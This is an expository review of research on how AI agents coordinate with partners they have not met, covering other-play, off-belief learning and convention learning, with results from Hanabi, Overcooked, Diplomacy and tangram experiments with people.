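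Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) measured this weakness in *Off-Belief Learning* by pairing newly trained other-play agents with several kinds of Hanabi partner. The agents averaged 21.77 points in cross-play with one another, 8.55 with a bot that imitated human games from an online platform, and 4.05 with a bot trained to hint mainly by colour. The other-play agents had consistently learned to use number hints to tell a partner to play a card. Separate training runs arrive at this convention independently, so it is not arbitrary in the way that a colour code is. But people use colour and number hints about equally, so the convention does not match how they play.

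A simpler game, from *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022), separates the two properties more clearly. Two players have five face-up cards each, and every card has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. One of the guesser's cards is the target, which only the hinter knows. The hinter shows the guesser one of the hinter's own cards, and the guesser then tries to pick the target. A person who wants their partner to pick 2B will show a 2B or, if they don't have one, a card with the same number or letter. Nothing in the rules makes this better than any other code, because the reward depends only on whether the guess is correct.

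Pairs of students guessed correctly 75% of the time, compared with 35% for pairs of other-play agents and 28% for random guessing. Ma and colleagues did much better with a network that received the features of each possible action as an input, so that it could compare them with the features of the cards it saw. They trained it by ordinary self-play, and the resulting agents fell into two groups. One group matched similar cards, as people do, and guessed correctly 77% of the time when students gave the hints. The other group showed the card least like the target. These agents also worked well with each other (71%), but agents from different groups almost always failed together. The new design made the human convention easy to learn, but the opposite convention was about as easy, and an agent could have identified the human one only with information about people.

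### When other-play has several solutions

Treutlein and colleagues found a year later that the argument for other-play as the best possible method has a gap, even when all agents use other-play. The argument assumes that the other-play objective has a single best solution, or at least that its best solutions work together.

They show that other-play can fail with two levers and two rounds. In each round the players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other did. The levers are interchangeable, so the players have to choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can be sure of matching again if both repeat their choice or both switch. If they don't match, they choose at random again. Either plan earns 0.5 on average and is optimal under other-play. But if one player plans to repeat after a match and the other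 plans to switch, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the average falls to −0.5.

Adding a third lever removes the problem. Once both players have pulled the same lever, it is the only one with a history and the other two are interchangeable, so both players should pull it again. With only two levers, the used and unused levers are each unique, so the players could coordinate by both repeating or both switching. People would probably follow precedent and repeat, but the other-play objective does not favor precedent. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the same fault, rather than imperfect training, may explain why the plain version of other-play scored more than eight points less in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi.

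To fix this, they add a tie-breaking rule that ranks the best solutions and always picks the same one. They prove that other-play with such a rule is optimal when the developers have no shared labels. In their experiments, the rule was a neural network with random but fixed weights that gave each solution a number, and the agents chose the solution with the highest number. This worked only because every developer used the same network, which is itself an arbitrary convention.

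Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the problem needs restating so that developers can share general ideas about how to train an agent, but not code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. "Repeat what worked" is presumably a general idea, and a person might think of it too.

### Off-belief learning

Other-play also needs a list of the game's symmetries, which developers can write down for Hanabi but not for most everyday work. *Off-Belief Learning* introduced a method of the same name in 2021 that needs no such list. It controls what an agent may infer from its partner's actions. During training, the agent interprets every past action as if it came from a fixed policy, usually one that acts at random, but expects all future actions to follow the policy it is learning. If a partner points out a green card, the agent learns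 only that the card is green, because a random player would be equally likely to give that hint whether or not the card was worth playing.

The paper demonstrates this with a game in which Alice sees a pet, either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Self-play agents use the light as a code. They earn 10 points with their own copies, but agents from separate runs lose 10 about half the time because they have learned opposite codes. Under off-belief learning, Bob interprets Alice's actions as if she had chosen them at random, so he learns nothing from the light. He can still identify the pet by seeing it, so Alice removes the barrier and earns 5 points with any partner trained the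 same way.

Because the starting policy fixes how agents interpret the past, the method has only one solution for a given starting policy and setting, and separate training runs should all reach it. Developers can then repeat the process, using the first solution in place of the random policy. An agent at this second level assumes that its partner gives hints for sensible reasons, and can infer more from them. The researchers trained four levels on two-player Hanabi:

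| Method | Score with its own copy | Score in cross-play | Score with the bot that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents use no conventions and still score almost 21 points, so conventions matter far less in Hanabi than the self-play agents' codes suggest. They also played much better with the imitation bot than other-play agents did, although other-play agents did slightly better with one another. By level 4, agents relied on colours and numbers about equally, as people do. Hu and colleagues take these results as support for the view that better zero-shot coordination leads to better play with people, but the imitation bot only approximates a human player.

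Off-belief learning also has limitations. When two players move at the same time, neither has a past action to interpret, and the method can settle on an arbitrary match, as self-play does. It also removes useful signals along with arbitrary ones. In the game of numbers and letters, Ma and colleagues found that off-belief learning did no better than chance, because players can send hints without penalty and the method gives such messages no meaning.

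### Newer methods

In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) improve on these results from 2020 and 2021 with agents that find symmetries for themselves. Each developer trains several self-play agents, searches for relabellings that leave the agents' scores almost unchanged, and then runs other-play with those relabellings. In two-player Hanabi, the average cross-play score was 4.02 for self-play agents, 8.61 for agents trained with the 120 known colour symmetries, and 21.64 for agents that found their own.

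The search can find relabellings that change how the game works but not how well good players score in it, so it prevents more kinds of private convention. Preventing these conventions can also lower scores. In the cooking game OvercookedV2, the method raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but its agents scored only about 28 with their own copies, compared with 162 for self-play agents.

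Self-play can also produce better cross-play than early results suggested. Forkel and colleagues trained ordinary self-play agents with an unusually large bonus for keeping their choices random, then made them always take their most likely action when tested. A completely random policy treats all colours alike, so a strong enough bonus pulls every training run towards the same symmetrical policy. On two-player Hanabi, these agents scored 24.45 in cross-play, slightly above the previous record of 24.30 from a version of off-belief learning. With a bonus one fifth as large, cross-play fell to 15.45. The original baseline's score of 2.52 was therefore due as much to how researchers usually set up self-play as to self-play itself.

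The random bonus can also prevent good coordination. In a version of the cat-and-dog game where showing Bob the pet takes 8 points off the score, the best symmetrical policy is still to show it, which earns 2 points in total. But Bob's choices are partly random during training, so he often fails to use the information, and Alice learns to end the game for 1 point instead.

All of these methods work by stopping agents from settling on arbitrary choices, so they don't help when every available choice is arbitrary. In October 2026, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested such a case in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two agents have to pick the same one of five cards, but the cards' colours and positions are shuffled separately for each agent, and no card is the odd one out. The agents can point at cards for seven steps before each chooses privately. Two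 people would watch each other and soon agree on a card, but agents trained with other-play alone and agents trained with the random bonus both matched no more often than chance.

Benintendi and colleagues added a signal modelled on joint attention, the human ability to notice what someone else is looking at and look at it too. At each step, an agent receives a map of the parts of the image that its partner's neural network weighted most heavily a moment earlier. The program translates this map into the agent's own shuffled view, so it marks the same card for both. Training also pushes each agent to attend to the objects its partner will attend to next. Agents from separate runs then matched 82% of the time. When the researchers removed any one of other-play, the attention map or the training on objects, cross-play fell back to about chance.

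The gain was smaller in a more complicated task. In OvercookedV2, where only one of two cooks knows the recipe, the method averaged 132 in cross-play, compared with 117 for other-play alone, and results varied considerably between runs. The agents' views of the kitchen overlapped for only about two thirds of each game, and the overlap was small. The method also requires a program that picks out the relevant objects during training, and Benintendi and colleagues tested it only with AI partners. A person can't send an attention map, so an agent would have to get the same information from something like the direction of the person's gaze.

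## How well do people work with AI partners that have their own conventions?

The 20-person test of other-play was too small to show how well people work with AI partners. Other researchers have run larger experiments with Hanabi and with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. These researchers compared the scores of teams with different AI partners, and most also asked participants what they thought of their partner.

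### Self-play agents in a shared kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the simplified game for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two players move around a small grid, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish for 20 points. They have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way. In one of the five kitchens, Coordination Ring, they walk around a central counter. They can both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, but they block each other if they choose different directions.

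Carroll and colleagues expected self-play to do worse here than in competitive games, because a cook loses points when the other cook plays worse than expected, while a chess program gains when its opponent does. To find out how much human examples would help, they recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They used half of the recordings to train a network to imitate human play, then trained an agent to score well with this imitator as its partner. They trained a second imitator on the other half and used it in place of a person in simulated tests.

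Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the stand-in for a human partner. They struggled even to match an agent that just imitated human play. The agent trained with that imitator did far better.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitator scored higher than the other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over self-play was significant (p = 0.01) but smaller than in simulation. The researchers had left out games in which participants ignored the cooking and got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With all the excluded games included, the difference from self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

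Carroll and colleagues think the gap shrank because real people adapt to their partner and the stand-in could not. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually expected everyone to move in one direction, and they kept colliding with a person going the other way until the person yielded. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and waited beside it while the person filled the other. People could learn to work around these habits, so a respectable team score may mean that the person did all the adapting. The experiment did not ask participants how they felt about that.

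### Practising with many different partners

Recording human games is expensive, so *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) presents a training method that doesn't need them. The method, fictitious co-play, begins with 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random starting point and so can settle on different conventions. It keeps three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. A new agent then practises with all 96 versions. These partners never change, so the new agent has to adjust to them.

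In the test, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games of Overcooked with changing partners. After every two games, they rated their preference between the last two partners. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soup than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that had trained together, or an agent trained with an imitator of human play (p < 0.001 for each). Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to all three, although its lead over the imitator-trained agent was narrow (p = 0.047). The fictitious co-play agent used both pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favored one.

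An agent can therefore learn to work well with people without seeing humans play. The experiment is weaker evidence that human examples are unnecessary, because the imitator learned from a third less data per kitchen than Carroll and colleagues used. A better imitator might have produced a stronger rival.

In the study, the imitator-trained agent and the population-trained agent helped participants deliver about the same amount of soup, but participants clearly preferred the imitator-trained agent (p = 0.003).

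### Why people can dislike a partner they score well with

The same split was much sharper in Hanabi. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) compared an other-play agent with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The other-play agent was the version with the extra prediction task, and it had the best published cross-play score at the time. Twenty-nine people played three games with each partner, without knowing which was which. The researchers expected people to score higher with the other-play agent and to like it more.

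Scores with SmartBot and the other-play agent did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), though a sample of 29 could easily miss a modest difference. Participants still favored SmartBot on seven of eight comparisons. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better, and considered it more reliable and the better player. They were divided only on mental workload. Three people scored 24 of the 25 possible points in a game with the other-play agent, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference rating. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

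Siu and colleagues explain this with two properties of a partner's behavior. Behavior is legible if it reveals what the partner intends, and predictable if it matches what people expect. Both properties support trust, the belief that the partner will help when the outcome is uncertain. In Hanabi, a player who spends a scarce hint on a card wants to see the partner act on it. If the partner discards the card, the team may still finish with a good score, but the player has learned that hints may be wasted. One participant complained about the other-play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Some people then stopped trying to work with the agent and their mental workload fell, so a low workload was sometimes a sign that the partnership had broken down.

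The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated the other-play agent much lower than the 10 less experienced participants did, but the two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts save effort by recognising familiar situations, which they can't do when a partner's moves make no sense to them. Experienced players also tend to agree on conventions before a game and review them afterwards. Similarly, someone who has kept a team's spreadsheets for years would probably be more annoyed by a new date format than someone who joined last week.

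The preference for SmartBot itself did not hold up well when Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 241 participants and eight agents in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. People rated SmartBot and other-play about equally. Agents trained by off-belief learning, which limits what an agent reads into its partner's past moves, were among the most popular, so people can evidently like a learned partner. Team score was still only weakly related to their opinions. Excluding a bot that played at random, its correlation with teamwork ratings was 0.20, so score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. People rated an agent lower for moves that looked irrational.

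### Game partners in 2025 and 2026

Carroll and colleagues wondered whether self-play would work better if agents trained in many kitchens, since habits suited to a single kitchen would then be less useful. Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tried this with a program that can generate billions of kitchens. They then tested the agents with 80 people in two kitchens the agents had never seen. The agents outscored fictitious co-play agents that had trained in those two kitchens, but scored lower than agents trained with E3T, a method that makes the practice partner partly random and trains the agent to predict its actions.

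Participants still rated the agents trained in many kitchens above E3T. They found these agents more adaptive and less frustrating, and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suspect that adapting sometimes lowered the score, because the agents went along with people's plans even when those plans were bad. E3T may have earned more points by sticking to its own plan.

The two aims need not conflict. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with many partners in many kitchens. The agent also learned to predict what would happen next in the kitchen, which requires some idea of what the other cook will do. When 73 people played with this agent and five other agents, teams with this agent scored highest. The players also rated it the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely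 to get in their way.

Other developers have focused on agents that infer what their partner is trying to do during the game. The agent in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) averaged 476 points with 66 participants, compared with 370 and 356 for two alternatives, and 48 of the 66 ranked it first. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), an agent that identified its partner's strategy and adjusted to it outscored the two agents it was compared with in a study of 119 people. Participants also trusted it more than they trusted one of those agents.

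These results are more encouraging than those from 2019 and 2021, but in each case the developers were testing their own method against older ones. Most development also relies on artificial partners. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) points out that researchers rarely check whether rankings from cross-play hold with real people, and announces a 100-participant study to test this.

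### Unfamiliar convention, low skill or failure to adapt

Suppose a person and an agent collide in Coordination Ring. The agent may always go clockwise, which the person had no way of knowing. One of them may be bad at steering. Or the agent may have had plenty of time to notice the person's direction but failed to adapt to it. Any of these would lower the team's score, so the score alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

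The simplest way to check an agent's skill is to pair it with a copy of itself. If it scores highly there but fails in cross-play, the cause is probably its conventions. The inference is weaker when the partner is a person, who may be slow or inexperienced. To allow for this, Carroll and colleagues trained one agent with the same stand-in for a person that they used for testing. With that stand-in, this agent scored well above the self-play agents, so the stand-in's limited skill could not explain their whole shortfall. Researchers can't run an equivalent check with a real person, because they can't copy the person to give an agent months of practice.

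An agent that works well with experts can still work badly with less skilled partners. Carroll and colleagues saw this in a program that planned the best joint route for both cooks. It did badly with the stand-in for a human, apparently because it planned as if its partner would move perfectly, and people are much slower. Strouse and colleagues tested this by removing the untrained and half-trained partners from fictitious co-play. The resulting agent still practised with 32 experts from separate training runs, but its deliveries with a stand-in for a human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game. Real participants also did significantly worse with it.

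Practice with weak partners teaches the agent to cope with them. It also exposes the agent to a much wider range of situations, because weak partners do strange things that experts never do. The comparison cannot separate these benefits, so it does not show that coping with weak partners matters more than knowing many conventions.

A lack of skill can look like a clash of conventions. When Jha and colleagues moved E3T and fictitious co-play agents to 100 new kitchens, the agents scored zero. They had learned sequences of steps for one room, such as walking to the third square and picking something up, rather than how to make soup in general. Agreeing on a convention, such as who goes clockwise, would not have helped them.

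Zhang and colleagues got closer to isolating the effect of convention by using a task that needs almost no skill. There are two goals, and two agents earn a reward only if they stand on the same one. Self-play agents trained with many arrangements of the goals could handle a new arrangement with a familiar partner, but did worse with a new partner. When both the partner and the arrangement were new, they earned about half as much as the agent that had also trained with varied partners. The agents could evidently reach the goals, so they must have either chosen between them in different ways or been too slow to follow one another. All the partners in this test were AI agents.

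*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that 25 people playing in Coordination Ring followed several different conventions. On average, they scored higher with an agent trained to handle deliberately different conventions than with an expert human partner. The researchers attribute this to the agent knowing several human-like conventions and coping when people departed from them.

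A one-minute game may end before either player has learned much about the other, so failure to adapt is easier to see in longer experiments. In *CooT* (2025), 36 people played eight consecutive rounds with each agent, and half of them chose the agent that adjusted to the history of play as their favorite. However, rising scores do not show who adapted. Scores rose during the 2021 Hanabi experiment, and Siu and colleagues attribute this to the participants learning to play with their partners.

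| Test | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pair the agent with its own copy, then with an equally skilled stranger | Whether skill alone explains a failure | Whether the agent could adapt, given time |
| Remove weak partners from training | Whether the agent needs practice with them | Whether it gains from their low skill or their variety |
| Move the agent to a new kitchen with a familiar partner | Whether it knows the task or only the room | Whether strangers can follow its habits |
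| Play many rounds with the same partner | Whether the team improves | Which of the two adapted |

A more direct experiment would use two agents, identical except that one always goes clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Half the participants would be told which one they had. If knowing the direction removed most collisions, unfamiliarity was the problem. If people still collided with an agent whose habit they knew, skill would be the more likely cause. Adding a third agent that could switch direction would show how much adaptation helps. The experiments by Carroll, Strouse and Siu did not make this comparison.

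### Partners that can talk

Unlike the cooks in Overcooked, an assistant can tell its partner its plans, such as "I'll go clockwise". *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language is enough for partners to coordinate. Two partners see the same ten tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes. One describes a figure, the other tries to pick it, and both then learn whether the choice was right. They swap roles every round for 50 rounds, so each figure comes up five times. Pairs of people usually end up with short names for the figures that only they would understand.

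In the first experiment, the researchers kept data from 109 students. They paired each student with another student or with OpenAI's GPT-5, without telling them which, and also paired GPT-5 with itself.

| Pair | Correct picks at the start | Correct picks at the end | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

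People and GPT-5 could each play the game, but they played it badly together, so low skill is a poor explanation. They had different conventions, with people mostly using comparisons such as "the ice skater" and GPT-5 listing shapes and their positions. GPT-5 also failed to adapt to its human partners. When it described a figure to a copy of itself, it stayed closer to the pair's previous description if that description had worked, but it showed no significant tendency to do this with a person. Students rated human partners as more helpful and more adaptable than GPT-5.

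In a second experiment with 142 participants, the researchers instructed GPT-5 to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Its descriptions became as short as those of human pairs, and participants liked it much better. Accuracy improved only slightly (p = 0.04) and remained well below that of human pairs. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need to interpret descriptions similarly as well as phrase them similarly. The result also suggests that people's ratings of an AI partner can be a poor guide to how well they work with it.

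*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng et al., 2026) used pictures of baskets and also found that people and models failed to develop conventions together. But pairs of models got worse over time, so the models may simply have been bad at the task.

Training can reduce the problem. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes a model trained on simulated games to make itself understood in few words. When it described ordinary photographs to human listeners, its messages became 41% shorter over a game while success rose by 16%. The model only gave descriptions, so the experiment did not test whether it could understand a person's shorthand. Both this model and GPT-5 date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

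Even the tangram game allows less conversation than an ordinary chat. A person who doesn't understand the description has to guess, because they can't ask which way the figure is facing. They also can't tell the model to call it "the ice skater" from now on. Being able to give such instructions may matter a great deal. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a plain-language description of the conventions that human Hanabi players use. The agents, which play by writing a program, then outperformed earlier methods when paired with a bot that follows such conventions. An ordinary other-play agent can't take in such a description. All the partners were bots, so it is unknown whether people would enjoy playing with the new agents.

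The silent games are therefore most informative about work in which an assistant acts before anyone can comment. An agent that reorganises a shared folder overnight is much like a cook who can't speak, and colleagues who open the folder have to adapt to what it did. The games are less informative about a user who is present and can correct the assistant in a sentence. They also give both players the same goal and a score that measures it, whereas a user who asks for a spreadsheet of deadlines may want it to be accurate, easy to read and consistent with last year's, without having decided which matters most.

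## How can an AI system learn conventions that people already use?

Self-play training contains no information about which of several workable conventions people use, so agents trained this way can learn conventions that people don't share. Developers can supply that information as a few examples of a group's behavior, a large archive of it, or a sentence describing it. They can also train an agent on many artificial conventions so that it recognizes a new one quickly, or train it to form conventions with a person during a conversation. Many of the systems below date from before 2025 and could only play games, but they help show what each kind of information contributes.

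### A few examples of a group's behavior

A self-driving car trained in simulation may learn never to hit other simulated cars, yet still drive on the wrong side of the road in the country where it ends up. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, tried to prevent this with a small sample of what the locals do. Their method needs a list of recorded situations, each with the action that a member of the group took. The agent then trains by self-play, but training also rewards it for giving the recorded actions a high probability. It maximises

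expected reward + λ × Σ log π(*a* | *s*),

where the sum runs over the recorded pairs of situation *s* and action *a*, π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent takes that action in that situation, and λ sets how much the recordings count.

The agent learns to drive through self-play, so a few recordings can be enough to show which equilibrium the group is in. This assumes that the group already follows one stable convention. That assumption rules out most possible behaviors before the agent sees any recordings.

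In one test, ten agents drove around a small grid, earning 1 point for each destination they reached and losing 5 for each collision. In some self-play runs all the agents learned to keep left, and in others they all learned to keep right. Twenty recorded actions, two from each agent, were enough to guide a new agent to the side the others used. An agent that only imitated those 20 actions could not drive well.

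In another test, a speaker had 20 symbols to choose from to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark (20 × 19 × 18). A new speaker could learn the existing code by imitation alone, since it needed only three symbols. Imitation alone failed badly for a new listener, which also had to learn how to reach the landmark. Adding self-play solved the problem with relatively few examples.

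The third test was a version of the stag hunt, in which two agents each earned 5 if they reached a stag together and 1 for each plant they gathered alone. Ordinary self-play never led to hunting, because an agent that tries it early in training usually reaches the stag without its partner. New agents often learned to hunt when they were given a moderate number of recordings from agents that did. Copying a group's convention can therefore lead an agent to a better solution than it would have found by itself.

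An assistant can learn a convention from recordings only if they include situations in which the possible conventions differ. If it finds only 03/04/2026 in a team's files, it can't tell whether the day or the month comes first, but a single 23/04/2026 shows that the day does. If half the team writes dates one way and half the other, the assistant has no clear convention to learn.

Too much weight on the recordings can even create a convention that no group would have. Lerer and Peysakhovich imagine five agents that each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If training forces one of them to choose A, the other four can settle on B, and none of those four gains by switching. To avoid this, a developer can reduce that weight, λ, to zero as training goes on, although a fixed λ caused no visible trouble in these experiments, which used only artificial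 partners.

### How strongly to follow an archive

With thousands of recorded games, a developer can train an imitator that predicts what people would do in most situations. The Overcooked researchers used such an imitator as a practice partner. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, instead used one as an anchor for an agent that plans ahead. Their method, piKL, chooses the policy π that maximises

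expected reward − λ × D(π, τ),

where τ is the imitator's policy and D measures how far π is from it. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(π, τ) = Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)).

It is zero if the agent takes every action exactly as often as the imitator does, and large if the agent favors actions that the imitator almost never takes. When each action *a* has a known expected reward *Q*(*a*), the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to

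τ(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

The agent starts from how often people take an action and multiplies this by a factor that grows with the reward.

For example, suppose that an imitator trained on a team's files writes DD/MM/YYYY 95% of the time and YYYY-MM-DD 5% of the time. An assistant that considers only how clear the dates are values the first format at 1 and the second at 1.2. Its choice then depends on λ:

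| λ | Chance of writing YYYY-MM-DD | Average clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 5% | 1.01 |
| 1 | 6% | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 28% | 1.06 |
| 0.05 | 74% | 1.15 |
| 0.02 | 99.9% | 1.20 |

The assistant will probably depart from the team's format only if the other format is better by more than λ × log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9λ. If λ is 0.1, the threshold is 0.29, so the assistant will usually keep the team's format when the other's advantage is 0.2. If the team's DD/MM/YYYY format would cause a payroll program to pay people on the wrong day, the advantage might be 1, and the assistant would switch 99.9% of the time. An agent with a single value of λ can therefore follow convention on small matters and still depart from it on large ones.

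But the penalty depends only on how rare an action is, and rare actions can be harmless. An assistant that picks an unusual name for a temporary file receives the same penalty as one that picks an equally unusual date format and breaks a colleague's import script. To distinguish these cases, the assistant needs a reward estimate that includes the effects on other people's work.

An agent can follow human habits without becoming weaker. In chess, the best available imitator of players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves. Jacob and colleagues added a search that looked ahead but stayed close to the imitator's choices, and accuracy rose to 54.3%. A search with a looser tie to the imitator predicted only 52.4%. Many settings of the search made the program both stronger and more human-like, probably because good players plan ahead and a pure imitator doesn't.

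### Diplomacy with and without human examples

The board game Diplomacy is a much harder test. Seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 wins. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk. They all write their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's attack only if the support order matches that attack exactly. Players therefore have to coordinate silently with their opponents. If all seven play equally well, each can expect a score of one seventh, or 14.3%.

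Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with, DORA scored an average of 87% over 26 games against top human players. It did much worse in the full game with agents that had learned from human games. DORA scored 11% when it played with six copies of SearchBot, a strong agent of this kind.

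DORA did badly among SearchBots, but one SearchBot among six DORA agents also scored only 1.1%, so DORA wasn't simply a weak player. Two separately trained versions of DORA also did badly together, with one scoring between 3% and 8% when it played with six copies of the other. By contrast, an agent that first learned to imitate people and then improved through self-play scored 36% among SearchBots.

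An agent that starts from human play can still drift away from it as training continues. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that agents trained without the piKL penalty predicted human moves less and less well as self-play continued, so they kept the penalty throughout training. They also replaced the single λ with a range of values, because some people stick closely to habit and others calculate more. The resulting agent, Diplodocus, uses the whole range to model other players but a low λ to choose its own moves. It therefore predicts that people will follow their conventions but has more freedom to look for a better move itself.

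The researchers then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one AI agent. The people knew that one player was an AI, but not which one. Each of four agents played 50 games:

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% | 1 |
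| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Practice with imitators of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues note that the scores' standard errors, 3 or 4 percentage points, are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. DORA beat top players one on one but was about average in a group of seven. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

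*Human-Level Performance in No-Press* (2020) mentions that earlier researchers had trained a system to imitate Diplomacy players using more than 150,000 games. Archives that large are rare. A high score in Diplomacy reflects skill at beating people as well as at working with them.

Hanabi isolates cooperation better because its players don't compete. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) paired people with partners they didn't know, some of whom were AI agents trained with human data. Overall, the agents outscored human experts who had each played for more than 500 hours. But when the partner was also an expert, the human experts clearly outscored the agents. The groups were small, so these differences are uncertain. The experts may have done better together because they share more specialised conventions than an agent can learn from a general archive.

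### A sentence of instruction

Describing a convention in a sentence is much easier than recording thousands of games. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) uses such sentences to steer self-play. The method needs an instruction and short descriptions of the partner's last move and each action the agent could take. A language model judges which actions fit the instruction, and self-play then trains the agent to favor those actions while still seeking as much reward as possible. The language model doesn't need to play well, because the agent learns to play well through self-play.

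The first test used a game with five balls, each worth 1 point or −1. Alice can see the values and Bob can't. Alice says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either takes a ball or ends the game. Any ball he takes goes back on the table with a value of −1. Self-play can settle on any code that links Alice's numbers to Bob's choices. When the instruction was "I should select the same number as my partner", all ten training runs reached a solution that people would find natural, in which Bob took the ball Alice named and ended the game when she repeated a number. The instruction didn't mention when to stop, so the agents learned that through self-play.

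Hu and Sadigh wrote two instructions for agents playing Hanabi. One was to play a card when the agent's partner hinted at the card's color, and the other was to play a card when the partner hinted at its number. Ten people each played one game with an ordinary agent, one with an instructed agent whose instruction they had not seen, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction.

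| Partner | Average score | Games lost by running out of lives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

Training an agent to follow a sensible convention did not help people who were unaware of it, but they did far better once they knew it. The sample is tiny, but the difference is large compared with the standard errors of about 2 to 3 points. The method's main benefit is therefore that it produces an agent whose habits can be described in a sentence that a partner can read.

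This approach fails when nobody can put the actions into words, as with the exact joint angles of a robot arm. The instruction also has to come before training. When Hu and Sadigh added the language model's preferences to an already trained agent, it played worse with copies of itself and only slightly better with instructed agents. Newer agents built on language models can instead read a description just before they play.

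### Practice with relabelled partners

Some agents will meet groups whose conventions nobody has recorded. In *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024) prepare an agent for this without data from people. Their method requires a collection of trained artificial partners and a list of the game's symmetries. In each practice game, the program picks a partner and relabels everything the agent sees and does. A partner that stops at red and goes at green may then appear to stop at blue and go at yellow. This way, a few partners can provide practice with many conventions.

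Other-play uses the same kind of relabelling to prevent arbitrary conventions. Here the partner already has a fixed convention, so the agent learns to recognise and follow it.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-round game that has ten identical levers. Players earn 1 point each time they pull the same lever, and after the first round the agent sees which lever its partner pulled. The agent trained with five partners, each of which always pulled its own lever, and then played with ten partners, one for each lever. An agent trained in the ordinary way earned 0.6 points on average, because it didn't adapt to the five levers it had never seen a partner use. An agent trained with relabelling earned 1.1, the best possible average, because it had a one in ten chance of matching in the first round and always matched in the second.

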